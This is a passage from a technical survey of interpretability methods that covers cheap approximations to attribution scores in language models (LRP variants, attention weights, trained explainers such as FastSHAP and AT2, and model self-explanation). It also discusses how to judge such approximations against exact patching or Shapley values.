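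On film reviews with Llama 2 7B, adding positional relevance to AttnLRP reduced one error measure from 7.63 to 6.52, a 15% reduction. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B, the reduction was 8%, and scores based on position alone did about as well as the combined scores. The method's last step adds up only positive contributions, so its final scores no longer sum to the output. Some of the improvement may come from this step and not from the positional information.

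RelP modifies attribution patching by multiplying the change in a component's activation by a coefficient from LRP instead of the gradient. It takes about as much computation as attribution patching. In the earlier normalisation example, the gradient wrongly estimated the patched state as (1, 1). Keeping the rescaling factor constant gives the exact answer, (0, 1), because the patch does not change the state's length. This may help explain RelP's gains on patches to the residual stream.

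The substitution can also make an estimate too large. In the two-clue example, the propagation rule predicts that removing one clue will cause a fall of 0.714, which is six times the true effect. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.005.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) scores components without a second prompt. Its method, LTP, starts from the weights that turn the model's final internal state into the target word's logit. It carries these weights backward through the layers, using AttnLRP's softmax rule, to get a corresponding list of weights at every point in the model. A component's score is the product of its output and the list at that point, so one backward pass is enough to score all components.

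On passages from a question-answering dataset, LTP took 129 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching. The gap was smaller on short factual prompts (5 seconds versus 15) because there were fewer parts to patch.

Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads on the name task. The two methods' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.80, and the methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The Spearman correlation was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. LTP is therefore better at finding the important heads than at ranking all of them.

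The attribution scores that Jantsch and colleagues compute depend on how much weight their method gives to the content that the model moves and how much to the signals that direct that movement, such as queries and keys. Scores for input words were most accurate with 50% to 70% of the weight on content, but scores for components were best with about 20%. Jantsch and colleagues use 50% throughout as a compromise.

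Conservation also holds only loosely in practice. The study measured the gap between the sum of the input scores and the target logit, where 0 is a perfect match. LTP scored 0.73 and gradient times input scored 1.01. The study did not test AttnLRP, so it does not show whether LTP improves on that method.

### The price of rules tied to one architecture

Every new kind of layer may need a new rule, and a missing rule can lower accuracy without causing a visible error. Mixtral, for example, uses a softmax to route each token to a few specialised subnetworks. Achtibat and colleagues started from CP-LRP and added their own rules one part at a time. The share of questions for which the top-ranked token was in the marked answer rose as follows:

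- 50% with CP-LRP throughout
- 70% with AttnLRP's rules for attention
- 78% with its rules for the gates inside the subnetworks as well
- 96% with its rule for the routing step as well

Some rules also need tuning. The basic rule produces noisy scores for vision transformers, so AttnLRP uses a version that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Its result on photographs was 6.19 with this version and 2.79 with the basic rule throughout. Achtibat and colleagues chose the settings using the same kind of removal test that they report, and they warn that other models may need different settings.

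The software takes work to maintain too. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) say in *Always Keep Your Promises* that AttnLRP's library needs a modified copy of each model it supports and covers only a few model families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and BERT. Their alternative, DynamicLRP, assigns rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep-learning software already records these operations to compute gradients, so the same rules can work on any architecture built from them.

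The record omits some numbers that LRP needs because gradients can be computed without them. For example, the slope of $a+b$ is 1 for both inputs, so the software does not store $a$ and $b$, which LRP uses to divide the relevance between the inputs. DynamicLRP postpones this step, continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$, and then divides the relevance.

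With rules for 47 operations, this LRP implementation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models, including speech recognisers and Mamba, which does not use attention. On a vision transformer, it matched AttnLRP's area between removal curves (1.46 for both). It was faster than AttnLRP (9.7 iterations per second against 6.0) but used more memory (1.6 GB against 0.96 GB). Plain gradient-times-input ran at 59.9 iterations per second, so LRP can be much slower in practice than an ordinary backward pass.

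Coverage means only that a rule exists for each step. Lee and Millan Arias measured the quality of the scores on four models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, and for the vision transformer they adjusted the rules to imitate AttnLRP's. Their rule for addition also differs from the basic one because it splits relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Contributions of 6 and −2 to an output of 4 would get relevance scores of 3 and 1, so the second input would appear to support the output even though it lowers it.

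### Raw attention weights

Attention weights require no backward pass or propagation rules, because the model already computes them in the forward pass. A user can take the last token's attention weights over all earlier tokens, either in the last layer or averaged over layers. The main practical obstacle is that fast implementations of attention don't store the weights, so reading them can require a slower one.

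Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often disagreed with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on how explanation is defined. They also argued that a fair test must consider the whole model, because attention weights do not vary independently of its other parts. In their view, the existence of other possible weights does not show that the actual ones are uninformative.

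Attention weights don't show how the model uses the information it gathers from each token. A weight of 0.9 on a token whose value is 0 contributes nothing, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 20 contributes 2. The weights are also the same no matter which possible next word one wants to explain. In later layers, the state at each token already contains information from other tokens.

Even so, raw attention did well in Jantsch and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B. One test zeroed the top-ranked tokens and the other kept only those tokens. The table shows the difference between the two results, where higher values are better.

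| Method | Factual prompts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

One of the two simple attention scores came second on every dataset. Averaged attention was nearly as good as LTP on questions whose answer is in one place in the passage, but much worse on reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

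Attention rollout, which multiplies the weights across layers to trace information back to the input, did worse than either. It also did worse than random order in Achtibat and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia text, scoring −3.49 against −0.07. Weighting the attention by its gradient before combining the layers raised the score to 9.79, close to AttnLRP's 10.93. The results therefore depend heavily on how the weights are combined, and some methods learn the combination from data.

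## Explainers trained to predict attribution scores

Most of the methods described so far compute attribution scores from scratch for every input. An alternative is to train a second network, the explainer, to predict the scores for a new input in one pass. Training the explainer requires many runs of the large model, but it happens only once. Researchers call this approach amortisation, after the accounting practice of spreading a large expense over several years.

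### FastSHAP

The obvious way to train an explainer for Shapley values is to collect thousands of inputs with their exact scores, but each would take $2^d$ model runs. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoid this by reusing KernelSHAP's regression. KernelSHAP solves a separate regression for each input. FastSHAP lets the explainer supply the coefficients and averages the squared error over all training inputs:

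$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim\pi}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $v_x$ is the value function for input $x$, $\theta$ is the explainer's weights, and $\pi$ is a distribution over partial subsets, proportional to their KernelSHAP weights. Each training step uses the model's outputs on a few masked copies of $x$ but requires no Shapley values.

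This works because, on each input, the Shapley values have the smallest average error of any scores with the correct total. A sufficiently flexible explainer can reach that minimum on every input at once, so the explainer with the lowest possible loss outputs exact Shapley values.

For "not good film", a training step might draw the copy "good film", for which the model outputs 1. If the explainer gives "good" 0.2 and "film" 0.1, it predicts 0.3, so training raises both scores slightly. Training on other copies lowers them again, until the scores approach the Shapley values of −1, 0 and 0. Even the Shapley values have an average squared error of 0.67, because the words interact. On real inputs nobody knows the lowest possible error, so the training loss doesn't show how close the scores are to the Shapley values.

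The scores also have to add up to the actual change in output. FastSHAP can enforce this by dividing any discrepancy equally among the parts. If the actual change is −1 and the explainer returns −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the scores total only −0.4, so each falls by 0.2, to −0.9, 0 and −0.1. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction brings the scores as a whole closer to the Shapley values.

On three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass, while the best sampling method needed 200 to 500.

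### Training on noisy scores

A simpler approach is to estimate the scores of each training input roughly, with a small number of runs, and train the explainer to predict these estimates. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, show when this works. Suppose each label $\tilde\phi(x)$ is the true score plus an error that averages zero for every input. The training loss then splits into two parts:

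$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(x;\theta)-\tilde\phi(x)\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(x;\theta)-\phi(x)\|^2+\text{noise}$$

The noise term doesn't depend on the explainer's weights, so the explainer that best fits the noisy labels also best fits the true scores. For example, if a word has a true score of 2 in four nearly identical sentences and the labels are 0, 3, 1 and 4, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 2.

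Bias in the labels does not average out. If the true score were 2 and every label were 0.5 too high, the best prediction would be 2.5, and more data would make the explainer more likely to learn that wrong value. Noise can still slow training, and an explainer that memorises each label will reproduce the noise instead of averaging it out.

Covert and colleagues tested this on an image classifier, with 196 patches per image. An explainer trained on KernelSHAP estimates was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 subsets, although its training labels used roughly a tenth as many. Labels from SGD-Shapley, a biased estimator, produced a poor explainer, as the theory predicts.

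Training an explainer can be worthwhile even when there are no new inputs to explain. One comparison fixed total compute at the equivalent of 2,440 KernelSHAP subsets per image. For collections of 250 to 10,000 images, using slightly fewer subsets and training an explainer with the remaining compute gave more accurate scores than using all the compute on KernelSHAP. Very noisy labels can still make the method fail, and Covert and colleagues say it is hard to know in advance how much compute the labels need.

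### When training pays for itself

If training takes as much compute as $C$ runs of the large model, a direct explanation takes $c$ runs and an amortised one takes $a$, then training pays for itself after

$$n=\frac{C}{c-a}$$

explanations. As a hypothetical case, suppose the labels take 500 runs for each of 2,000 texts, training the explainer takes as much compute as another 50,000 runs, and each new explanation takes two. The total for training is 1,050,000 runs. The break-even point depends heavily on the alternative:

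| Alternative | Runs per explanation | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 2,000 | 526 explanations |
| Sparse regression | 32 | 35,000 explanations |
| One gradient | 3 | 1,050,000 explanations |

Jethani and colleagues report running times that show the same pattern. On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, training FastSHAP took 694 minutes, while KernelSHAP took 454 minutes per 1,000 images. FastSHAP therefore saves time overall only after about 1,500 images. Integrated gradients took less than a minute per 1,000 images, so FastSHAP would need about 800,000 images to save time over that method. A new version of the large model may require retraining FastSHAP, which would then have to explain as many images again to make up for the added training time.

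### An explainer for models that read images and text

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues adapted FastSHAP to models that answer questions about images. They wanted to measure how much each part of the input pulls the model towards the answer it would give without seeing the image. Their explainer, Seq2SHAP, is a six-layer transformer that reads the large model's internal states from a middle layer, so it can handle inputs of varying length.

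FastSHAP runs the explained model on new masked copies of its inputs throughout training, which would take too long with a large model. Seq2SHAP instead computes KernelSHAP estimates from 512 stored runs per training question and trains on those estimates, which makes it closer to stochastic amortisation. But its loss compares the directions of the predicted and estimated scores instead of taking their squared difference, so the argument about noise averaging out does not strictly apply.

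With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, Seq2SHAP produces an explanation in 0.13 seconds, compared with 23.4 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 subsets. Each Seq2SHAP explanation needs two runs of the large model and one of the explainer. Training also requires about 5 million stored runs for about 9,800 questions, so Seq2SHAP uses fewer runs overall only after roughly 3,300 explanations. However, KernelSHAP with only 200 subsets was slightly more accurate than Seq2SHAP, and compared with that version, Seq2SHAP saves runs only after about 25,000 explanations. Neither estimate includes the time needed to train the explainer.

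The reported correlations with KernelSHAP are high, at 0.989 and 0.991 on two datasets, but they are for a single summary score per question, which measures the overall pull towards the text-only answer. Part of the training loss directly penalizes errors in that summary score. The scores of individual words and image regions could be less accurate, because their errors can cancel in the average.

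### Learning which attention heads to trust

An explainer can be much simpler if it starts from the attention weights. Plain averages of these weights are unreliable, partly because only some heads track the information the model uses. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, fit one coefficient per head. Their method, AT2, scores source $s$ as

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

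where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. If one head has a coefficient of 3 and pays 0.6 of its attention to a sentence, it adds 1.8 to the sentence's score. A head with a coefficient of zero adds nothing, however much attention it pays.

To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model on 32 copies of each of 2,000 texts, with about half the tokens missing from each copy. They chose the coefficients whose summed scores correlated best with the measured log-odds of the answer. Doubling every score leaves the correlation unchanged, so AT2's scores show which sources matter more but not how far the probability would fall without them.

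Fitting AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Each explanation then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. AT2 uses less total compute than a 32-run regression like ContextCite's after about 2,000 explanations.

On Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as a separate regression fitted to many model runs for each text, and consistently better than gradients or averaged attention. It also worked on a small reasoning model, where it attributed the final answer to sentences in the model's intermediate steps. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked the model the same question again, its answers on HotpotQA improved.

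*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reasoning models that process images. Its explainer, VSTREAM, scores image regions while the model is still writing its reasoning. Training took about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, scoring ten tokens of reasoning took 0.024 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for AttnLRP. The two methods' scores had almost the same correlation with the measured effects of blocking regions (0.72 and 0.71). Random scores, which one would expect to correlate at about 0, reached 0.31, so these correlations may overstate both methods' accuracy.

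### Asking the model to explain itself

The explainer that takes the least compute is the model itself, since users can ask it what influenced its answer. AlMarri and colleagues compared such statements with SHAP values for four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models predicted loan repayment, company bankruptcy and the expiry of professional licences. The researchers asked each model whether each feature's impact would be positive, neutral or negative, then compared the answer with the correlation between the feature's value and its SHAP score across 250 cases.

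The models' answers matched the SHAP values for 25% to 50% of the features on average, and for 29% to 57% when the prompt also asked for a reason. Guessing would match about 33%. Some of the clearest mismatches involved the most important features. AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models respond to feature names, treating a word such as "profit" as positive regardless of how that feature affects their own predictions.

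However, the experiment is a weak test of self-knowledge. The model was asked what impact a feature would have "on the classification task", not on its own prediction, so it could describe the real world correctly and still be marked wrong. It was also given only the feature's name, not a particular case, and the SHAP values were rough estimates from four random orders.

### Training a model to predict its own interventions

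In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer more precise questions. In one task, Qwen3-8B received a multiple-choice question followed by a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer, a trained copy of the same model, predicted whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. In the other task, it predicted how activation patching would affect the completion of prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the output would change and what the new output would be.

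| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen predicted a change on only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the answer changed on about half. Training made a large difference, and the model learned to explain itself better than a different model did.

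Li and colleagues attribute this advantage to a model's privileged access to its own internals. But in a third task, describing what activates the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, the older Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 itself. An explainer may therefore only need internals similar to those of the model it explains.

These predictions don't yet save computation. Removing the hint and rerunning the model takes one run, while the explainer needs a run and also has to generate a reply. For activation patching, the explainer also needs the replacement activation as an input, which requires first running the model on the second prompt. The explainer would save computation only if it could report the effects of many interventions in one reply, which these two tasks did not test.

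### Unfamiliar inputs

An explainer may perform well on new examples of a familiar task but not on another kind of task. Kang and colleagues trained VSTREAM on one type of question at a time and tested it on the others. The table shows the correlation with measured effects for two of the five types.

| Training data | Maths questions | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Maths questions | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Documents | 0.53 | 0.70 |
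| All five types | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| None (averaged attention) | 0.39 | 0.42 |

An explainer trained on the wrong type of question lost about half of its advantage over averaged attention. Training on mixed data avoided this loss. AT2 did about as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on the test task, but both training sets were ordinary text. Seq2SHAP's test on an unseen dataset is also fairly easy, because that dataset and most of the explainer's training data consist of yes-or-no questions about photographs from the same collection.

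The large model's mistakes can also fall outside an explainer's training data. Kang and colleagues trained VSTREAM only on examples that the model answered correctly. VSTREAM's accuracy stayed stable during correct reasoning but dropped at about a fifth of the way through incorrect reasoning. The scores may therefore be least reliable when someone is trying to find out why the model went wrong. Kang and colleagues describe the drop as an early warning, but a user can detect it only by measuring the true effects, which requires the masked runs that the explainer was meant to avoid.

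### Updated models

An update to the explained model can make an explainer's scores wrong without changing them. FastSHAP's explainer, for example, reads only the input. Suppose a film-review model relies on "wonderful", and an update makes it rely on "five stars" instead. For "A wonderful film, five stars", the explainer will still give all the credit to "wonderful". The correction for the total won't reveal the error, because the model's output on the full review is still 1.

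AT2 and Seq2SHAP take the updated model's attention weights or internal states as input, so their scores can change with the model. But their own weights were fitted to the old version, in which a given attention head or internal signal may have played a different role.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly explainers become outdated. Li and colleagues kept the explained model fixed and trained only the explainer, so even their self-explaining model describes the version of itself from before that training. Llama 3's success in explaining Llama 3.1 suggests that related versions have similar internals, which could make retraining easier. However, Li and colleagues trained that explainer on Llama 3.1's features, so the result doesn't show that an old explainer works on a new model without retraining.

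### Errors without a warning

A trained explainer returns a complete set of scores even when they are wrong. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant review that a classifier labelled negative. A slower, more accurate method attributed the label partly to the words "not amazing". The trained explainer missed those words and highlighted "Better than" in "Better than most chain pizza".

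Two measures can flag some of these errors. One is how much the scores disagree among 20 explainers trained from different random starting points. The other is the explainer's error on each input, as predicted by a separate network. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used these measures to select the half of the inputs with the most reliable scores. On the restaurant reviews, the mean squared error was 0.07 for that half and 0.11 overall. On a dataset of toxic comments, it was 0.007 for that half and 0.032 overall.

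For the flagged inputs, their method combines the explainer's scores with a sampled estimate:

$$\lambda\,\phi_{\text{explainer}}+(1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{sampled}}$$

They choose $\lambda$ separately for each level of uncertainty, using other inputs for which they have a second sampled estimate. With a $\lambda$ of 0.25, a word that scores 0.4 from the explainer and 0.8 from sampling gets a combined score of 0.7. On the toxic comments, replacing the explainer's scores entirely with estimates from 12 random orders increased the error, but combining the two reduced it.

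Both warning measures can miss errors that come from the training data. If the labels are biased, all 20 explainers can produce the same wrong scores. The network that predicts errors also learns from sampled estimates, and it may fail on the same unfamiliar inputs as the explainer.

Li and colleagues' trained model was wrong on about one in six hint questions. Its wrong predictions have the same form as its correct ones, so the wording of a self-explanation may not reveal an error. They advise checking self-explanations against actual interventions when the stakes are high.

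## Comparing a cheap score with the exact one

If the exact score is feasible to compute for at least a sample of inputs, researchers can compare it with the approximate score on that sample. The two will rarely match perfectly, and how well the approximate method appears to do depends on how the researchers measure agreement.

### Two methods and five sentences

Suppose removing any one of five sentences from a text lowers the model's output by an amount that depends only on that sentence. Method A always returns half the exact effect. Method B gets the sizes roughly right but ranks two pairs of sentences in the wrong order.

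| Sentence | Exact effect | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Method A does better on three common measures and Method B on the other two:

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Recall of the top sentence | 100% | 0% |
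| Mean absolute error | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| R² over all 32 masked copies | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Correlation ignores scale, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Method A is the better choice for someone deciding which sentence to read first, but it underestimates the effect of deleting that sentence by half. This error is easy to correct, because one exact run on sentence 1 reveals the factor of two, and a few more can show whether the same factor applies to the other sentences.

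Recall of the top items depends on how many items count as top. Method B misses the top sentence, but both methods find the top two. Recall also doesn't measure how important a missed item is. On GPT-2's name task, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 most important attention heads. The one it missed was apparently the head mentioned earlier whose true rank was 7th.

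R² tests predictions for copies of the text with several sentences missing, so errors in the same direction add up. Method A's scores for the full text total 10.5 instead of 21. Method B's errors mostly cancel, and its scores total 20.

Mean absolute error can favour a method that misses every important component. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000 components have an effect of 1 and the other 990 have an effect of 0.01. A method that scores the ten important components at 0 and gets the rest exactly right has a mean error of 0.01. A method that gets the ten exactly right but scores each of the others at 0.03 has a mean error of about 0.02. In other cases, a few large errors can dominate the average. In an example from GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error.

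### Conflicting results for the same method

GIM, the modified backward pass that aims to capture joint effects, did well when its developers tested it on circuits. But when Zhang and Wang used it to estimate the effects of single attention heads, it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On GPT-2's name task, its error on the five most important heads was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. GIM was also worse at recovering the top heads in 17 of 18 comparisons.

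Both sets of results can be right, because they measure error against different references. Suppose two heads can stand in for each other, so that patching either one changes the output by 0.1 but patching both changes it by 2. A method that gives each head a score of 1 overstates the effect of patching either head alone by 0.9, but its scores add up to the exact effect of patching both. A method that gives each head 0.1 matches the single patches but predicts only a tenth of the joint effect. Someone looking for a whole circuit may prefer the first method, while someone planning to patch one head needs the second.

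The measured error also depends on which components are tested. In a separate comparison on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. In their main tests, which cover only the five heads with the largest effects, attribution patching's error on this model was between 22% and 69%. The smaller comparison probably averages over many heads with near-zero effects.

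Percentages from different studies can therefore differ widely even for the same model. For factual recall on Gemma-2-9B, attribution patching had an error of 61% in Zhang and Wang's tests and 1.8% in those of Zhang and colleagues. The first figure covers only the five most important attention heads, while the second covers all the neurons in a layer. The studies also scaled the errors differently, altered the prompts in different ways, and measured different outputs.

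An approximate method can rank heads well and still give scores far from the exact ones. Zhang and Wang report Kendall correlations, which are the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Attribution patching's highest correlation was 0.72, on factual recall with Gemma-2-2B, which means that about 86% of pairs were in the right order. On the same model and task, its error on the five most important heads was 52%.

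Lower average error doesn't always help find the most important components either. Guided-AP uses a few exact patches to correct the remaining estimates. One variant chooses which heads to patch using curvature estimates from earlier prompts. In one test on the name task with Qwen3-8B, this variant reduced the average error by 11%, but recall of the ten most important heads fell from 99.2% to 97.0%. A likely reason is that the variant patches the heads with the largest predicted errors, which aren't always the heads with the largest effects.

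### Exact Shapley values with a negative R²

R² on masked inputs can be negative, which means the surrogate predicts the model's outputs worse than always guessing their average would. Butler and colleagues say their earlier work found negative R² values for Shapley values. Some of the inputs had hundreds of words, so those Shapley values must have been estimates. Sampling error may have lowered their R², but exact Shapley values can also have a negative R².

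Suppose a model outputs 1 if a contract contains all three conditions for a refund and 0 otherwise. Each condition has a Shapley value of 1/3. A weighted sum with these scores is right about the empty contract and the full one. But it predicts 1/3 for each of the three copies with one condition and 2/3 for each of the three with two, when the true output is 0 in all six cases. Its total squared error is

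$$3\times\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2+3\times\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2=\tfrac{5}{3}$$

The average output over the eight copies is 1/8, and always guessing this has a total squared error of only 7/8. The R² of the exact Shapley values is therefore

$$1-\frac{5/3}{7/8}\approx-0.90$$

The weighted sum with the highest R² gives each condition 1/4 and starts from −1/4 instead of 0. Its R² is 0.43, but it predicts only 0.5 for the full contract. The Shapley values must add up to the whole change from the empty contract to the full one, while R² weights every masked copy equally, and most copies lack at least one condition.

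A researcher who used R² to judge estimates of Shapley values would therefore prefer scores of 1/4 to the exact ones. R² is a reasonable measure if the aim is to predict masked outputs, but it doesn't measure how far an estimate is from the Shapley value.

### What "over 90% fidelity" means

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu and colleagues report that explanations of small proxy models achieve over 90% fidelity compared with explanations of the target. This figure is a ratio of two accuracies at predicting the target's answers on masked copies, so it doesn't show that the two sets of scores differ by less than 10% or that they rank the same words highest.

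On multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, LIME explanations of GPT-4o correctly predicted its answers on 88.0% of masked copies. Explanations of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 predicted GPT-4o's answers on 82.2%, which is 93% of GPT-4o's own figure. But the 82.2% covers only questions to which both models originally gave the same answer, while the 88.0% covers all questions. Averaged over all questions in the five subjects, Qwen's figure is 78.1%, or 89% of GPT-4o's. Excluding the disagreements is defensible because the screening procedure would send those questions back to GPT-4o, but the 93% then describes only the questions that the proxy handles.

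A larger problem is that a surrogate can predict most answers without identifying any important words. Suppose masking changes GPT-4o's answer on only 20% of the copies. An explanation that gives every word a score of zero and always predicts the original answer would be right on the other 80%. That is 91% of the 88.0% that GPT-4o's own explanations achieve, enough to pass a 90% threshold. Qwen's explanations would improve on this constant guess by 2.2 points, compared with 8 points for GPT-4o's own, or only about 28% as much.

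The 20% is hypothetical, but other results in the study suggest that knowing the original answer accounts for much of the measured fidelity. For explanations of the smallest Qwen model (half a billion parameters), average accuracy was 55.6% on all questions but 72.6% on those where the model's answer matched GPT-4o's.

The ratio can exceed 100%. On high-school chemistry with KernelSHAP, explanations of the smallest Qwen model predicted GPT-4o's answers on 73.4% of masked copies, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o's own explanations. The difference is within the margin of error, and the two figures again cover different sets of questions. A ratio above 100% also doesn't mean that the small model's scores match GPT-4o's perfectly.

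Reporting the accuracy of the constant guess would make such ratios much easier to interpret. Another option is to compare predicted probabilities instead of answers, since masking a word can make an answer less likely without changing it.

### Testing the scores in use

Liu and colleagues also tested whether proxy explanations lead to good decisions. In the first test, they shortened prompts for GPT-4o by removing the lowest-scoring worked examples, as long as the model's performance stayed above 90% of its original level. They repeated this 15 times for each of eight tasks, with different examples and questions.

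| Basis for removing examples | Average share removed |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP explanations of GPT-4o | 60.5% |
| KernelSHAP explanations of a small Qwen model | 55.4% |
| LLMLingua, a prompt-compression method | 50.3% |
| Random choice | 45.9% |

On average, the proxy explanations achieved 91.3% of the compression that GPT-4o's own explanations did, but random deletion achieved about 75%. The proxy improved on random deletion by 9.5 percentage points, about two thirds of the 14.6-point improvement from GPT-4o's own explanations. This is still a useful result for a method that uses far less computation, and the comparison is more informative than the fidelity ratio because it includes a random baseline.

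In the second test, the researchers added poisoned examples to the prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative score.

| Task | Random deletion | Proxy explanations | GPT-4o's own explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 87.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Completing a description (HellaSwag) | 88.4% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 79.6% | 90.7% | 91.5% |

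Here the proxy achieved more than 90% of the improvement over random deletion on every task. One reason may be that the decision depends only on the sign of each score. The first test requires ranking the least useful examples, which is harder. Neither test requires the sizes of the scores to be accurate, so good results don't justify using a proxy's scores to predict how far GPT-4o's accuracy would fall without a particular example.

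### Scores that vary between prompts

An approximate score can match the exact score on one prompt, but the exact score may be very different on the next. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a component's patching effect as a random quantity that depends on both the prompt and the altered prompt that supplies the replacement activation. Researchers usually want the average effect over all prompts of a certain kind, which they have to estimate from a sample.

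To separate this variation from approximation error, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every connection between components in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They did this for only one model and task because exact patching takes two forward passes per connection for each prompt. Zhang and Wang count 32,491 connections in GPT-2, so 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million passes. The exact effects varied widely between prompts of the same kind, and attribution patching added noise.

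Suppose a head has exact effects of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 on four prompts, and an approximate method gives it 0.5 every time. The method's average is correct, but its mean absolute error on single prompts is 0.35. Its accuracy therefore depends on whether the user wants to explain one output or describe the head's usual role.

Variation between prompts also limits how much a more accurate score helps. If a head's exact effect has a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts, its average over 50 random prompts has a standard error of $0.4/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.06. Reducing an approximation error of 0.01 would hardly improve that average, so it would be better to use the compute to run more prompts. If the approximation error is 0.2 and always in the same direction, more prompts won't reduce it, and exact patches are the better use of compute.

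Small changes in scores can have larger consequences when researchers select a circuit. If the cut-off is 0.10, a connection whose average moves from 0.101 to 0.099 drops out. Méloux and colleagues measure this instability by comparing the sets of connections $E_1$ and $E_2$ in two circuits with the Jaccard index:

$$J=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 80 have 120 different connections between them, so their index is 80/120, or 0.67.

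They also measure circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. The two measures can give conflicting results. If a model has two redundant routes to the same answer, two circuits could each reproduce its outputs perfectly but share no connections.

To test how the choice of prompts affects the circuit, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with replacement, and searched for the circuit again in each. They also rephrased the prompts, added random noise of different strengths to the inputs, and combined the scores using the median instead of the mean. The circuits changed substantially in nearly all of these tests, which used GPT-2 Small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Much larger models may behave differently, but these results are a reason to repeat an analysis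 with different prompts and settings before trusting a circuit.

### What to report

To judge a comparison between cheap and exact scores, a reader needs to know:

- **The reference score:** what the researchers removed or replaced, whether they changed one part at a time or several together, and which output they measured. If the reference is itself an estimate, they should also report how closely two independent estimates agree.
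- **The parts:** how many there are, and whether the result covers all of them or only those with the largest effects.
- **The measures:** at least one for the ranking and one for the size of the errors, along with the result for a trivial method such as a constant guess or random deletion.
- **The inputs:** how many there are, how the researchers chose them, and how much the exact scores and the errors vary between them.
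- **The compute:** how much each method used to reach a stated accuracy, including any exact runs used to correct or train it.

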